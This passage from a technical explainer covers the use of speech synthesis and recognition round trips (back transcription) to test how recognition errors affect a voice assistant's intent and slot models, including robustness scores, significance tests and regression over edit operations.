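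One written command can be read aloud in many good ways. During training, FastSpeech 2 uses the true durations, pitch and loudness from the recordings, which makes the task easier. During synthesis it predicts them from the text and always gives the same plausible reading. Tacotron 2 varies more because dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, stays on in one part of its decoder during synthesis, so one reading of "amy" may lead to an error while the next does not. A careful test would fix the random seed or synthesize each command several times.

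| | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | phonemes from a conversion program | letters |
| Spectrogram | all frames in parallel | one frame after another |
| Timing | predicted duration of each phoneme | attention and a stop signal |
| Typical risk | wrong phonemes for rare words | wrong sounds, skipped or repeated words |
| Repeated runs on the same text | same audio | slightly different audio |

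Kubis and colleagues paired both with the same vocoder, HiFi-GAN, so any difference in results between the two comes from the earlier steps. A mel spectrogram leaves out much of the detail of a waveform, including phase, the position of each sound wave within its cycle. In *HiFi-GAN*, Kong, Kim and Bae (2020) trained a generator to fill in this detail while two discriminator networks learned to tell its output from real recordings. One discriminator examines every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh sample of the waveform, which exposes faults in the regular vibrations of voiced speech. The generator has no random input and always turns a given spectrogram into the same waveform.

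When HiFi-GAN generated speech from spectrograms of real recordings, listeners rated it 4.36 out of 5, compared with 4.45 for the original recordings. Spectrograms predicted by a synthesizer tend to be smoother and less detailed, as Shen and colleagues found with Tacotron 2, so the audio in a round trip is probably somewhat worse than the speech in that test.

Both synthesizers were trained on LJ Speech, which contains about 24 hours of one person reading aloud, split into 13,100 short clips. Every command in the 2023 experiments therefore has the same voice and an audiobook reading style. The ready-made FastSpeech 2 model came from *fairseq S^2* (2021), an open-source toolkit for speech synthesis.

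### Two recognizers

The main 2023 experiments used Whisper, and a second set used wav2vec 2.0. Both use a neural network to convert audio into vectors, but they produce text in very different ways.

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the supervision is "weak" because nobody guaranteed that these transcripts were accurate. An encoder processes up to 30 seconds of audio, and a decoder writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the audio and the text it has already written. Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model conditioned on audio. It tends to produce text that is likely and also matches the sound. In the example, "a mail" is grammatical, while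 a recognizer that treated each word separately might have written "an mail".

This preference for likely text can hide a synthesizer's mistakes, because Whisper may transcribe a badly pronounced word correctly if the rest of the sentence makes it obvious. It can also add words that were never spoken. Early versions of Whisper often added a guess at the speaker's name, which was almost always wrong, because many transcripts on the internet include speakers' names. Radford and colleagues removed this behaviour by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names.

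Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on the raw text of transcripts, so it also learned spelling, digits, capitals and punctuation from them. They discarded transcripts entirely in capitals or lower case, because these probably came from other recognizers. Whisper would therefore normally write the example command with an initial capital and a final full stop, unlike the lower-case text in MASSIVE. Since Kubis and colleagues found a changed text for only about 40% of the commands, they must have removed most such differences before comparing. Some remained, such as "10" for "ten" and "pm" for "p. m.", which are among the most frequent changes on their lists. Another change, "ollie" for "olly", a name users call the assistant, is at or near the top, although the two spellings sound identical.

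Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) first trained *wav2vec 2.0* on audio without transcripts. They hid about half of the time steps in each recording and trained the model to identify the right representation of each hidden step among 100 wrong ones from the same recording. This taught the model a lot about speech sounds but nothing about spelling. They then fine-tuned it on transcribed speech with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method in which the model assigns a character or a blank to each step of about 20 milliseconds. Merging repeated characters and then deleting blanks gives the final text. For example, "t t – e n n", where "–" is a blank, becomes "ten".

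The version of wav2vec 2.0 that Kubis and colleagues used was trained to transcribe speech on 960 hours of audiobooks. It outputs letters but not digits, so it can't write "ten" as "10". It also lacks Whisper's text-generating decoder and more often spells an unclear word by its sound, which can produce a string that isn't a word. An optional language model can choose between spellings. Whisper's errors are thus more often real words in a fluent sentence, while those from wav2vec 2.0 are more often misspellings that an NLU model may never have seen in training.

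The audiobooks used to train wav2vec 2.0 come from LibriVox, a collection of public-domain recordings that also contains the LJ Speech readings. The round trip therefore tests this recognizer on speech that closely resembles its training data, and the recognizer probably performs better in the test than it would with people talking to a device at home.

### Separating the synthesizer's mistakes from the recognizer's

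The stored texts alone don't show which component caused a change. To find out, Kubis and colleagues drew a random 10% of the commands that Whisper had transcribed differently from the reference text. An annotator listened to each synthetic recording and chose whether the reference text or Whisper's transcript was closer to it, without knowing which was the original.

| Text closer to the recording | FastSpeech 2 | Tacotron 2 |
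|---|---|---|
| Reference text | 66 | 73 |
| Transcript | 16 | 19 |
| Both equally close | 33 | 29 |
| Total | 115 | 121 |

More than half of the changes look like genuine recognition errors. In about a quarter, the recording was equally close to the intended words and the transcript, as one would expect for pairs such as "ten" and "10" or "olly" and "ollie". In roughly one in seven, the recording was closer to the transcript than to the intended words, so the synthesizer had probably said something else.

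These shares are approximate because a single annotator judged about 120 recordings for each synthesizer. The annotator saw both texts while listening, which makes unclear speech easier to understand. Someone who heard only the recordings might have found more mispronunciations.

### Components available in 2026

A team starting now would probably choose newer models, but the procedure would be the same. *M5-TTS* (2026) presents a synthesizer built as a language model. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a synthesizer that can imitate a new voice from a sample of speech (zero-shot voice cloning). Other candidates are Qwen3-TTS and MOSS-TTS, which *Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (2026) cites among recent systems. Another is VoxCPM2, which has two billion parameters and supports 30 languages (*VoxCPM2 Technical Report*, 2026).

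Voice cloning matters most for this test because it lets a team try the same command in dozens of voices and capture some of the differences between speakers that Feng and colleagues found.

Newer synthesizers still make mistakes. When Zuo and colleagues gave VoxCPM2 a Swahili sentence about an internet speed of "300 Mbps", the transcript was one short phrase repeated over and over, with a character error rate of 634%. It is unclear from the transcript whether the synthesizer repeated itself or Whisper invented the repetitions. A team can catch many such cases by checking whether the audio is far too long or too short for its text.

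Many recognizers are also available. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of recognizers, listed 86 models on 27 March 2026, of which 74 were open-source. Some use a large language model as the decoder. Recent recognizers include Qwen3-ASR and Granite-speech, both cited in *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026). A decoder trained on large amounts of text should make fewer nonsensical errors than wav2vec 2.0, but its remaining errors may be harder to notice because they read well. Whisper large-v3 is still common in research, and both Choi and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues used it in 2026.

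For a team testing its own assistant, the best recognizer is the one the assistant uses, even if others rank higher on leaderboards, because the round trip is meant to expose the NLU component to that recognizer's errors. The synthesizer only stands in for the user, so the team can choose whichever one pronounces the commands most accurately and offers the most varied voices.

### From the speech chain to TextAttack

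Researchers first connected synthesizers and recognizers in a loop to train them. *Listening while Speaking* (Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura, 2017) took the idea from the human "speech chain", in which speakers monitor their own voices as they talk. Its system synthesized a written sentence, passed the audio to the recognizer, and used the difference between the original sentence and the recognizer's output as a training signal. It also ran a loop from speech to text and back to speech. With both loops, the system could learn from text without recordings and from recordings without text.

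In their first experiment, a recognizer trained on 10,000 matched pairs of speech and text had a character error rate of 10.1%. Adding 40,000 unmatched sentences and 40,000 unmatched recordings reduced this to between 5.4% and 5.8%, depending on the settings. All the speech in this experiment was synthetic and came from Google's text-to-speech service.

The name "back transcription" comes from Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *BTS*. It echoes back-translation, a method that creates training data for machine translation by translating text from the target language into the source language. Park and colleagues ran ordinary text through a synthesizer and a recognizer to obtain pairs of flawed and correct sentences, then trained a model to restore the correct ones. Training such a model would otherwise require human annotators to correct many transcripts. The model was effective on errors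 such as badly transcribed foreign words.

In both earlier uses, the goal was to reduce the difference between the two texts. Kubis and colleagues instead left the errors in place and added the NLU model to measure how much those errors affect an assistant.

A version of their round trip is available in TextAttack, a Python library that Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) created for testing language models with altered inputs. The library builds each test from four parts: a goal, such as making a classifier give a wrong answer; constraints on which changes are acceptable; a transformation that alters the text; and a method of searching through the altered versions. The round trip is one of the transformations, called `BackTranscription`.

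The source code of TextAttack shows that by default it synthesizes the text with FastSpeech 2 and HiFi-GAN, converts the audio to the 16,000 samples per second that Whisper expects, and returns Whisper's transcript. Anyone using it to reproduce the 2023 results should know about several details:

- The default recognizer is the "base" version of Whisper, with 74 million parameters, whereas Kubis and colleagues used the "large" version, with 1.55 billion. The smaller model will usually make more errors.
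- The code doesn't tell Whisper which language to expect, so the model has to detect it from the audio. This can go wrong with very short commands.
- The transcript keeps Whisper's capitals and punctuation, so nearly every lower-case command will look changed unless the user normalizes the text first.
- The class returns only the new text. The user has to run the NLU model on both versions and store the results.

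The class description also swaps the two models' abbreviations, describing ASR as producing the speech and TTS as transcribing it, but the code uses them in the right order.

### What the test requires and what it omits

Besides the synthesizer and the recognizer, the test requires only labeled written commands. The labels can follow any scheme, and the NLU model can have any architecture. Without labels, one could still compare $b$ with $a$ and count how often the result changes, but could not tell whether a change made it better or worse.

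However, the commands must represent what people say, because the synthesizer reads exactly what is written. Written commands contain few hesitations, false starts or corrections such as "Monday, no, Tuesday". Users often repeat a misunderstood request more slowly or in other words, but a test of single commands doesn't include these second attempts or interruptions.

The standard procedure also sends the synthetic audio directly to the recognizer, so it leaves out the effects of echo, distance from the microphone, and background noise such as traffic or a television. It uses a single voice, so it doesn't cover differences in accent, age and speaking rate either.

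Some of these gaps are easy to fill. A team can use several voices and mix noise or echo into the audio before the recognizer transcribes it. Hesitations and corrections take more work, because someone has to write them into the commands and decide where they belong. Lee and colleagues trained a simulator to place them realistically.

Most of these omissions make synthetic speech easier to recognize than real speech, so the test misses failures that users would encounter. Mispronounced names and misread numbers make it harder to recognize, which adds failures that users would not encounter. Both kinds of error can occur in the same test, and the five stored items don't show which is larger.

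## Scoring what the round trip changes

A round trip produces a pair of results for every command. Teams usually summarise these pairs as the drop in accuracy between the reference texts and the transcripts. Kubis and colleagues argue that this figure hides some of the changes, and they propose six robustness scores instead. Their scores cover only commands whose text changed, which works well for comparing NLU models but can mislead when the recognizer changes.

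### Three kinds of change

The table shows the three ways a result can change. The examples are illustrative, but the counts come from Kubis and colleagues' intent model, with FastSpeech 2 as the synthesizer and Whisper as the recognizer.

| Change | Example | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to incorrect | The user asks about rain. The model returns a weather query from the reference text and a transport query from the transcript. | 176 |
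| Incorrect to a different incorrect | The user wants to switch on a smart plug. The model returns a music request from the reference text and an alarm from the transcript. | 36 |
| Incorrect to correct | The user wants a joke. The model returns a factual question from the reference text and a joke request from the transcript. | 16 |

The result stayed the same for the other 2,746 of the 2,974 test commands. The third kind of change, where a recognition error helps, can happen because a wrong word pushes the model towards the right intent by chance, or because the recognizer replaces an unusual word with one that is common in the NLU model's training data.

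### What accuracy and F1 leave out

The round trip changed 228 of the 2,974 results. In 176 cases a correct intent became wrong, in 16 a wrong intent became correct, and in 36 one wrong intent replaced another. Accuracy fell by only (176 − 16)/2,974, or 5.4 percentage points, because the improvements offset some of the losses and changes between wrong intents don't affect accuracy.

In this experiment the cancellation is minor, because recognition errors rarely help. Across the domain, intent and slot models that Kubis and colleagues tested with Whisper, improvements made up at most 10% of the changes. Changes from one wrong result to another made up 9% to 30%, so they are the larger omission. They can matter in a real assistant. Suppose the NLU model always mistakes a certain smart-plug command for a music request, and the developers have added a rule that redirects it. If a recognition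 error makes the model classify the command as an alarm request instead, the rule no longer applies.

Cancellation is a bigger problem when the two conditions are similar, such as two versions of a recognizer. Research on compressed language models shows how large it can get. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that many answers flip between correct and incorrect after compression even when accuracy hardly changes. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared 1,707 pairs of published results and found that the share of answers that flipped was typically about five times the change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of these the two models got different questions right.

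A change in F1 is harder to interpret than a change in accuracy. When a prediction goes from correct to incorrect, precision and recall fall for the right intent, and precision falls for the wrongly chosen one. When a prediction changes from one wrong intent to another, precision rises for the first and falls for the second, although the user is served no better or worse.

The effect on the average depends on how common the two intents are. Suppose four test commands are recipe requests, and the model finds three of them and never assigns the recipe intent to any other command. The F1 for that intent is 6/7, or about 0.86. If the model now mistakes a command for a recipe request that it previously mistook for a calendar request, the recipe F1 falls to 0.75. The calendar intent has far more commands, so its F1 barely rises, and the macro-averaged F1 falls. The reverse change would raise the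 macro-averaged F1.

### The six robustness scores

The robustness scores cover only commands whose transcript differs from the reference text. For these commands there are five possible outcomes:

| Symbol | Result before | Result after | Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ (kept) | correct | correct | 849 |
| $L$ (lost) | correct | incorrect | 176 |
| $W$ (wrong twice) | incorrect | the same incorrect result | 73 |
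| $M$ (moved) | incorrect | a different incorrect result | 36 |
| $G$ (gained) | incorrect | correct | 16 |
| Total | | | 1,150 |

Kubis and colleagues publish $L$, $M$ and $G$, but the other counts have to be derived from their tables. The published $R_{123}$ is 0.8017, so the 228 changed results are 19.83% of the commands with changed text, which gives a total of 1,150 such commands. Similarly, the published $R_1$ of 0.8283 implies that the model had interpreted 1,025 of these commands correctly before the round trip. $K$ and $W$ follow by subtraction. With these counts, all six scores match the published values to four decimal places. The total also fits the listening test, which used a tenth of the changed commands and had 115 recordings.

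The digits in each score's name show which kinds of change affect the score: 1 for correct to incorrect, 2 for one incorrect output to another, and 3 for incorrect to correct. A plus sign means that the third kind counts in the model's favour instead of against it.

| Score | Commands counted, among those with changed text | Formula | Intent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{123}$ | all | $\frac{K+W}{K+L+W+M+G}$ | 922/1,150 = 0.802 |
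| $R_{13}$ | correct before, after or both | $\frac{K}{K+L+G}$ | 849/1,041 = 0.816 |
| $R_{12}$ | all except those that went from incorrect to correct | $\frac{K+W}{K+L+W+M}$ | 922/1,134 = 0.813 |
| $R_1$ | correct before | $\frac{K}{K+L}$ | 849/1,025 = 0.828 |
| $R_{123+}$ | all | $\frac{K+W+G}{K+L+W+M+G}$ | 938/1,150 = 0.816 |
| $R_{13+}$ | correct before, after or both | $\frac{K+G}{K+L+G}$ | 865/1,041 = 0.831 |

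Kubis and colleagues match each score to a type of system:

- $R_{123}$ suits an assistant in which later software uses the NLU result whether or not it is correct, as with the redirecting rule for the smart plug. They note that such post-processing is common in industry.
- $R_{13}$ suits a model that receives both typed and spoken commands and should treat them alike. Even an improvement counts against the model here, because the typed and the spoken version of a command got different results. $R_{123}$ also works for this purpose if changes between wrong results matter.
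- $R_{12}$ suits a model followed by a component that corrects its mistakes, such as a rule-based post-processor.
- $R_1$ is meant for tracking how many commands a recognizer breaks from one version to the next.
- $R_{123+}$ suits an assistant whose later software works properly whenever the NLU result is correct, but may react badly if one wrong result replaces another.
- $R_{13+}$ suits a test of the NLU model on its own, and is the closest of the six to a difference in accuracy.

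Gains don't cancel losses even in $R_{13+}$. It equals $1 - L/(K+L+G)$, so gains only enlarge the denominator. If a round trip broke 100 commands and fixed 100 others, accuracy would stay the same, but $R_{13+}$ would still be below 1.

The choice of score makes little difference for the intent model, since all six scores lie between 0.80 and 0.83. The range is wider for the slot model in the same experiment, from 0.34 for $R_{123}$ to 0.42 for $R_{13+}$. The slot model's output changed from one wrong set of slots to another for 227 commands, so whether a score counts these changes matters more.

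### How a better recognizer can lower the score

All six scores are calculated only on commands whose text changed. This is sensible for comparing two NLU models on the same transcripts, because including the 1,824 commands whose text did not change in the round trip would make every model look good. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *When LLMs get significantly worse* for detecting whether a modified language model has become worse. They recommend removing test questions on which the answer is unlikely to flip, because these lengthen the test without adding information.

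Comparing recognizers is different because they don't all change the same texts. Suppose a new version of the recognizer changes the text of only 400 commands that the NLU model had interpreted correctly, down from 1,025, and 100 of those 400 now get a wrong intent.

| | Old recognizer | New recognizer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands correct before, with changed text | 1,025 | 400 |
| Of these, incorrect after | 176 | 100 |
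| $R_1$ | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Share of all 2,974 commands broken | 5.9% | 3.4% |

The new recognizer breaks 76 fewer commands, but $R_1$ falls from 0.83 to 0.75 because the remaining errors are more harmful on average. Kubis and colleagues recommend $R_1$ for tracking successive versions of a recognizer, but it is poorly suited to that use.

This situation is plausible because errors on rare words, including many names, are the hardest to fix. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) reports that one recognizer missed 1.5% of the common words in human-read audiobooks, but 32.9% of the very rare ones. An improved recognizer may well stop dropping "a" and "the" long before it can spell every name in a contacts list.

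The published slot results show a mild case of the same problem. With Whisper as the recognizer, the round trip broke 507 commands with FastSpeech 2 and 509 with Tacotron 2, yet $R_1$ is 0.40 with FastSpeech 2 and 0.44 with Tacotron 2. Tacotron 2 scored higher because its round trip changed more texts without doing much more damage. In the comparison between Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, Whisper does better on both the scores and the total damage.

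The denominator also depends on how the team normalizes the texts. Differences such as "10" for "ten" probably leave most intents intact, so counting them as changes raises the intent scores. If 150 of the 1,150 changed texts differed only in this way and kept their results, removing them would lower $R_{123}$ from 0.80 to 0.77. The same differences can lower slot scores, because a strict comparison of values counts "10" as a mistake.

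A simple remedy is to report the share of all commands whose result changed alongside $R_{123}$. It is 228/2,974, or 7.7%, and it is the product of two factors:

$$\underbrace{\frac{228}{2974}}_{7.7\%} = \underbrace{\frac{1150}{2974}}_{38.7\%} \times \underbrace{\frac{228}{1150}}_{19.8\%}$$

The first factor is the share of texts that the synthesizer and recognizer changed. The second is $1 - R_{123}$, the share of those changes that altered the intent. A better recognizer should lower the first factor, even if the second goes up.

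Researchers in other fields face the same choice of denominator when they compare old and new versions of a model. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the "negative flip rate" as the number of results that go from correct to incorrect, divided by the number of test examples. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the same name but divides only by the number of examples that the old model got right. For the 176 broken commands, the first definition gives 5.9% and the second just under 7%, while $1 - R_1$ is 17.2%. The first is the safest for monitoring a recognizer because its denominator stays the same between versions.

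Shapira and colleagues add more and more noise to synthetic speech and plot the task score against WER, rather than reporting a single conditional score. A model's "noise-toleration point" is the lowest WER at which its score is significantly worse than on perfect text, and the area under the curve summarises its results over the whole range. This method can compare language models at equal WER, but it needs several rounds of recognition instead of one.

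### Testing whether the drop is real

A drop in accuracy could be an accident of which commands are in the test set. The two accuracies come from the same commands, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the commands that are correct in one condition and incorrect in the other. If recognition errors were as likely to fix a command as to break it, $L$ and $G$ would be about equal. The test statistic measures how far apart they are:

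$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G} = \frac{(176-16)^2}{176+16} \approx 133.$$

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so there is no real doubt that the round trip lowered intent accuracy. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact, one-sided version of the test, which treats the 192 commands like tosses of a fair coin. The chance of at least 176 heads is below $10^{-34}$.

The test gives the same result for the 1,150 changed commands as for all 2,974, because commands with the same outcome in both conditions do not affect it. It also excludes the 36 changes from one wrong intent to another, so it tests the drop in accuracy, not $R_{123}$.

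The pairing also narrows the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the drop, based on the paired counts, is 4.5 to 6.3 percentage points. Treating the two accuracies as independent makes the interval about twice as wide, and a team could then dismiss a smaller but real drop as chance. Neither interval accounts for variation between voices, synthesizers or recognizers, so a second voice could give a result outside both.

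For a single round trip, the test's result is hardly surprising. The test is more useful when a team wants to know whether one of two NLU models, or one of two recognizers, is really better than the other. $L$ then counts the commands that only the first system gets right, and $G$ counts those that only the second gets right.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the two systems are equally good, since the test set may be too small. Singh recommends stating in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then testing whether the true difference lies within that margin. The number of test items needed depends on how often exactly one of the two systems is correct. If that happens on 6.5% of commands, the rate in the intent experiment, and the systems are in fact equally accurate, Singh's formula gives about 1,000 commands for a margin of two percentage points. For a margin of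 one point it gives about 4,000, which is more than the English test set of MASSIVE contains.

Kübler and colleagues note that a large language model can answer the same text differently depending on the hardware, or on which other requests it processes at the same time, even with sampling turned off. Some flips in a round trip may therefore be noise unrelated to recognition errors. A team can estimate how many by running the NLU model a second time on commands whose text did not change and counting the answers that differ.

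### Wrong in the same way twice

$R_{123}$ measures consistency and is the only one of the six scores that doesn't require labels. It also counts a wrong result as a success if the model repeats it, although this doesn't help the user. In the intent experiment, 73 of the 922 successes are of this kind.

Repeated mistakes are common in other tests of consistency too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave two language models several variants of finance questions, such as versions with different wording or reordered answer options. When a model's answer was wrong, its answers were still highly consistent across the variants in 60% of cases. In 77.7% of those consistent cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Voice commands are very different from finance questions, but a consistency test without labels can miss repeated errors in both.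 Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample first to see how many errors the consistency check misses.

$R_{12}$ and $R_{123+}$ also count the 73 repeated mistakes as successes, while $R_1$, $R_{13}$ and $R_{13+}$ leave them out. Leaving them out doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that answered every command with "play music" would still get a perfect 1.0 on all six scores. Its result would never change, and the few commands it got right would stay right. A robustness score is therefore meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy on the reference texts, which was 88% for the intent model.

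### Scoring slots one at a time

The six scores treat all the slots in a command as one result, so a command with four slots counts as incorrect if the recognizer garbles one. With FastSpeech 2 and Whisper, $R_1$ for slots is only 0.40. Kubis and colleagues concede that this rule may be too strict and list finer scores for slots as future work. Scoring whole commands is standard elsewhere, though. Kuo and colleagues, for example, use exact match as their main joint measure.

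Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceCodeBench*, show that results under such a rule depend strongly on the number of values. They had people read out workplace texts containing details such as dates, phone numbers and file paths, and ran 19 recognizer configurations on the 300 recordings. In recordings with three such details, the recognizers got 83.6% of the details right, and 63.5% of the transcripts had every detail right. In recordings with seven or eight, they got 84.8% of the details right, but only 41.4% of the transcripts had every detail right, because there were more details to get wrong.

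This accounts for only part of the low slot scores on MASSIVE, where most commands are short. Bastianelli and colleagues counted an average of 0.97 slots per sentence in SLURP, from which MASSIVE takes its English text. The standard measures in the 2023 experiment also suggest that counting slots individually would not make the damage look much smaller. Slot F1, which does this, fell by 19 points, while the share of commands with fully correct slots fell by (507 − 26)/2,974, or about 16 points. Scoring only changed texts and comparing values strictly probably lower the scores more.

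A score per slot could follow the same logic as $R_1$. For every command with changed text, one would take the slots that the model had extracted correctly from the reference text and count how many are still correct after the round trip:

$$R_{\text{slot}} = \frac{\text{slots correct before and after}}{\text{slots correct before}}.$$

In the earlier email example, the round trip turned "amy" into "emmy" and "ten" into "10" but left the third slot intact. The whole command counts as a failure, but $R_{\text{slot}}$ is 2/3 if "10" is an acceptable form of "ten", and 1/3 if it isn't.

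The team therefore needs a rule for comparing values. Baumgartner and colleagues accept a different format if the original value can still be recovered from the transcript. They accept a phone number without its hyphens but reject "500 micrograms" for "500 mg". They had a language model apply the rule, and human reviewers agreed with all 200 decisions they checked. The team also has to decide which slots to compare when several share a label, such as two dates. Bastianelli and colleagues pair each predicted slot with the correct one whose value is closest.

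$R_{\text{slot}}$ doesn't cover slots that the model adds after the round trip, because they have no counterpart in the earlier result. *Speech To Semantics* (2020) uses a semantic error rate that does include them. It divides the total number of missing slots, extra slots and slots with wrong values by the number of slots in the correct result, counting a wrong intent as a wrong value. Like WER, this rate can exceed 1. The paper pairs it with the share of commands that contain any error, which is a sensible combination for a round trip too.

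Counting slots individually still gives every slot the same weight. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that their own measures penalize a wrong dosage no more than a mistyped name.

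## Finding which recognition errors do the damage

A robustness score shows how often the round trip changes the NLU result, but not which recognition errors are responsible. A team needs to know this to decide what to fix, such as whether to add contact names to the recognizer's vocabulary or retrain the NLU model on text with digits. Kubis and colleagues look for harmful errors statistically, by finding which errors tend to occur in commands whose result changed. Shapira and colleagues repair one type of word in the transcripts and measure how much the results improve.

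### Turning differences into edit operations

The statistical method first aligns each reference text with its transcript. The Ratcliff-Obershelp algorithm finds the longest run the two texts share, then searches the parts to the left and right of it in the same way until nothing more matches. Unlike the alignment used for WER, this one doesn't always have the fewest possible edits.

In the earlier email example, the reference text is "send an email to amy about the meeting at ten" and the transcript is "send a mail to emmy about the meeting at 10". The longest shared run is "about the meeting at". To its left, the texts also share "send" and "to". This leaves three mismatched pairs: "an email" and "a mail", "amy" and "emmy", and "ten" and "10".

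Handwritten rules then convert these pairs into edit operations, which are instructions for changing a wrong word in the transcript into the right one:

| Transcript | Reference text | Edit operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | an | `a[add_suffix_n]` |
| mail | email | `mail[add_prefix_e]` |
| emmy | amy | `emmy[replace_amy]` |
| 10 | ten | `10[replace_ten]` |

Other operations delete or insert a word, split one word into two, or join two words. All the operations change the transcript into the reference text, so `a[del]` means the recognizer added an "a", not that it dropped one.

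Similar operations can also correct a recognizer's output. *Tag and correct* (Ziętkiewicz, 2024) trained a model to tag each word of a transcript with the edit it needs, which reduced WER by 21% to 25% on assistant commands in Spanish, French and German. The model uses general operations where possible, such as "add an s", because each one covers many words. Each feature in Kubis and colleagues' regression combines an operation with a particular word, so "mail" for "email" and "mails" for "emails" count as different errors, and the misspellings of "olly" are spread over several features.

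### From edit operations to a coefficient

Each command becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every edit operation that it needs. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the round trip harmed the NLU result and 0 if it didn't. The team can choose what counts as harm, and whether to look at domains, intents, slots or all of them together. For their published ranking, Kubis and colleagues count any change in the result as harm, as in the score $R_{123}$. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of harm from the edits $x_1$ to $x_K$:

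$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_K x_K.$$

A positive coefficient $\beta$ means that harm is more likely when the edit is present. With only one edit in the model, the coefficient follows directly from a table of counts. According to the published figures, the round trip with Tacotron 2 and Whisper changed 1,212 texts and altered the slots in 768 of them. Suppose that "emmy" replaced "amy" in six of these texts, and that the slots changed in five of the six:

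| | Slots changed | Slots unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Commands with "emmy" for "amy" | 5 | 1 |
| Other commands with changed text | 763 | 443 |

The formula, which Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019), in *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, give for a single yes-or-no feature, is the logarithm of the odds ratio:

$$\beta = \log\frac{5 \times 443}{1 \times 763} \approx 1.07.$$

The odds of a changed result are thus about 2.9 times as high when "emmy" replaces "amy". If "mail" replaced "email" in 40 texts and the slots changed in 16 of them, the coefficient for that error would be about −0.99. The error would be much more common but less harmful than the average one.

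The full regression estimates all coefficients together because a transcript often contains several errors. In the email example, the slots changed because of both "emmy" and "10". The regression can separate their effects only if other commands contain one of these errors without the other.

### Frequent errors and harmful errors

Kubis and colleagues compare the 20 most frequent errors with the 20 that the regression ranks as most harmful. With FastSpeech 2, 14 of the most harmful errors are missing from the list of frequent ones, and with Tacotron 2, 16 are missing. Some examples:

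| Reference text | Transcript | Synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| boil | bowl | FastSpeech 2 |
| macs | max | FastSpeech 2 |
| inr (probably the Indian rupee) | inner | FastSpeech 2 |
| amy | emmy | Tacotron 2 |
| pawel's | paul's | Tacotron 2 |
| email | may | Tacotron 2 |
| pondichery | pondicherry | both |

Most of these errors affect a name or another word that carries much of the meaning. The frequent errors include "ollie" for "olly", "mail" for "email", and extra words such as "a", "to" and "and", none of which is on the harmful lists. A team that fixed the most common errors first would spend much of its effort on harmless ones.

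The last row of the table reflects a mistake in the reference text rather than a recognition error, since "Pondicherry" is the usual spelling of the Indian city. Another harmful error, `""[add_before_dot]`, is ambiguous. Kubis and colleagues interpret it as a missing full stop at the end of a command, but other operations of this form insert a word, so it may refer to the spoken word "dot", as in an email address.

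The most common types of error also depend on the material. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that ordinary words were the largest group of wrong words in English dictation, at 46% to 63% depending on the recognizer. In the meeting transcripts that *OSynth* (2026) analysed, about two thirds of the differences were in names, numbers and dates, and acronyms or compound words. A list of workplace jargon helped more with names than with numbers.

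### What the coefficients can establish

The two lists may overlap so little partly because coefficients for rare edits vary widely by chance. Some will be very high even if the errors are no worse than average. In the invented "emmy" example, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 25. If the slots had changed in four of the six commands instead of five, the coefficient would be 0.15 instead of 1.07. If they had changed in all six, the formula would divide by zero, and the coefficient would be infinite.

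Statisticians call this last problem separation. It is likely here because an error inside a slot value nearly always changes the result. Šinkovec and colleagues recommend Firth's correction, which for a simple table means adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. In the example where all six results changed, the coefficient would then be about 2.0. In simulations, the correction was usually more efficient than collecting more data until the separation disappeared, which in some settings took more than ten times as many observations on average.

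Many edits in this kind of data are rare. In Ziętkiewicz's correction data, about 15% of the edit operations occurred only once, and the tagging model learned only the 150 most frequent. A regression could likewise leave out very rare edits or pool similar ones, for example by treating all misspellings of a contact's name as one error.

Edits that occur together cause a different problem, because the regression has little basis for separating their effects. The harmful list for FastSpeech 2 contains both `6am[del_prefix_1]` and `at[add_after_six]`, which probably come from the same change. The recognizer writes "at six am" as "at 6am", and the rules describe this as two edits. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the developers of the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, illustrates the difficulty with data on wages. Age and work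 experience rise together, and when the model was fitted repeatedly to different parts of the data, one coefficient was positive whenever the other was negative. Leaving out age made the coefficient for experience much more stable.

Even a stable coefficient doesn't prove that an error caused the harm. The list of harmful errors for Tacotron 2 includes extra words such as "by" and "will", which may be there only because they occur in transcripts where the recognizer also got more important words wrong. An error may also be common in unusual commands whose results change easily for other reasons.

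Kubis and colleagues chose logistic regression because its coefficients are easy to interpret and the model fits their data well. But a model with many rare features can fit the data it was built from well by chance. The model would be more convincing if it predicted harm in commands left out of the fitting, or if the same errors ranked highly when the regression was repeated on random subsets of the data. They report neither test, nor confidence intervals for the coefficients, so the ranking is best used as a list of errors to examine first.

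An error can also have a high coefficient but do little damage in total because it is rare. An error that occurs in six commands and ruins five matters less to users than one that occurs in 300 and ruins 30. To set priorities, a team should multiply how often an error occurs by how much it raises the probability of harm.

### Formatting differences on the lists

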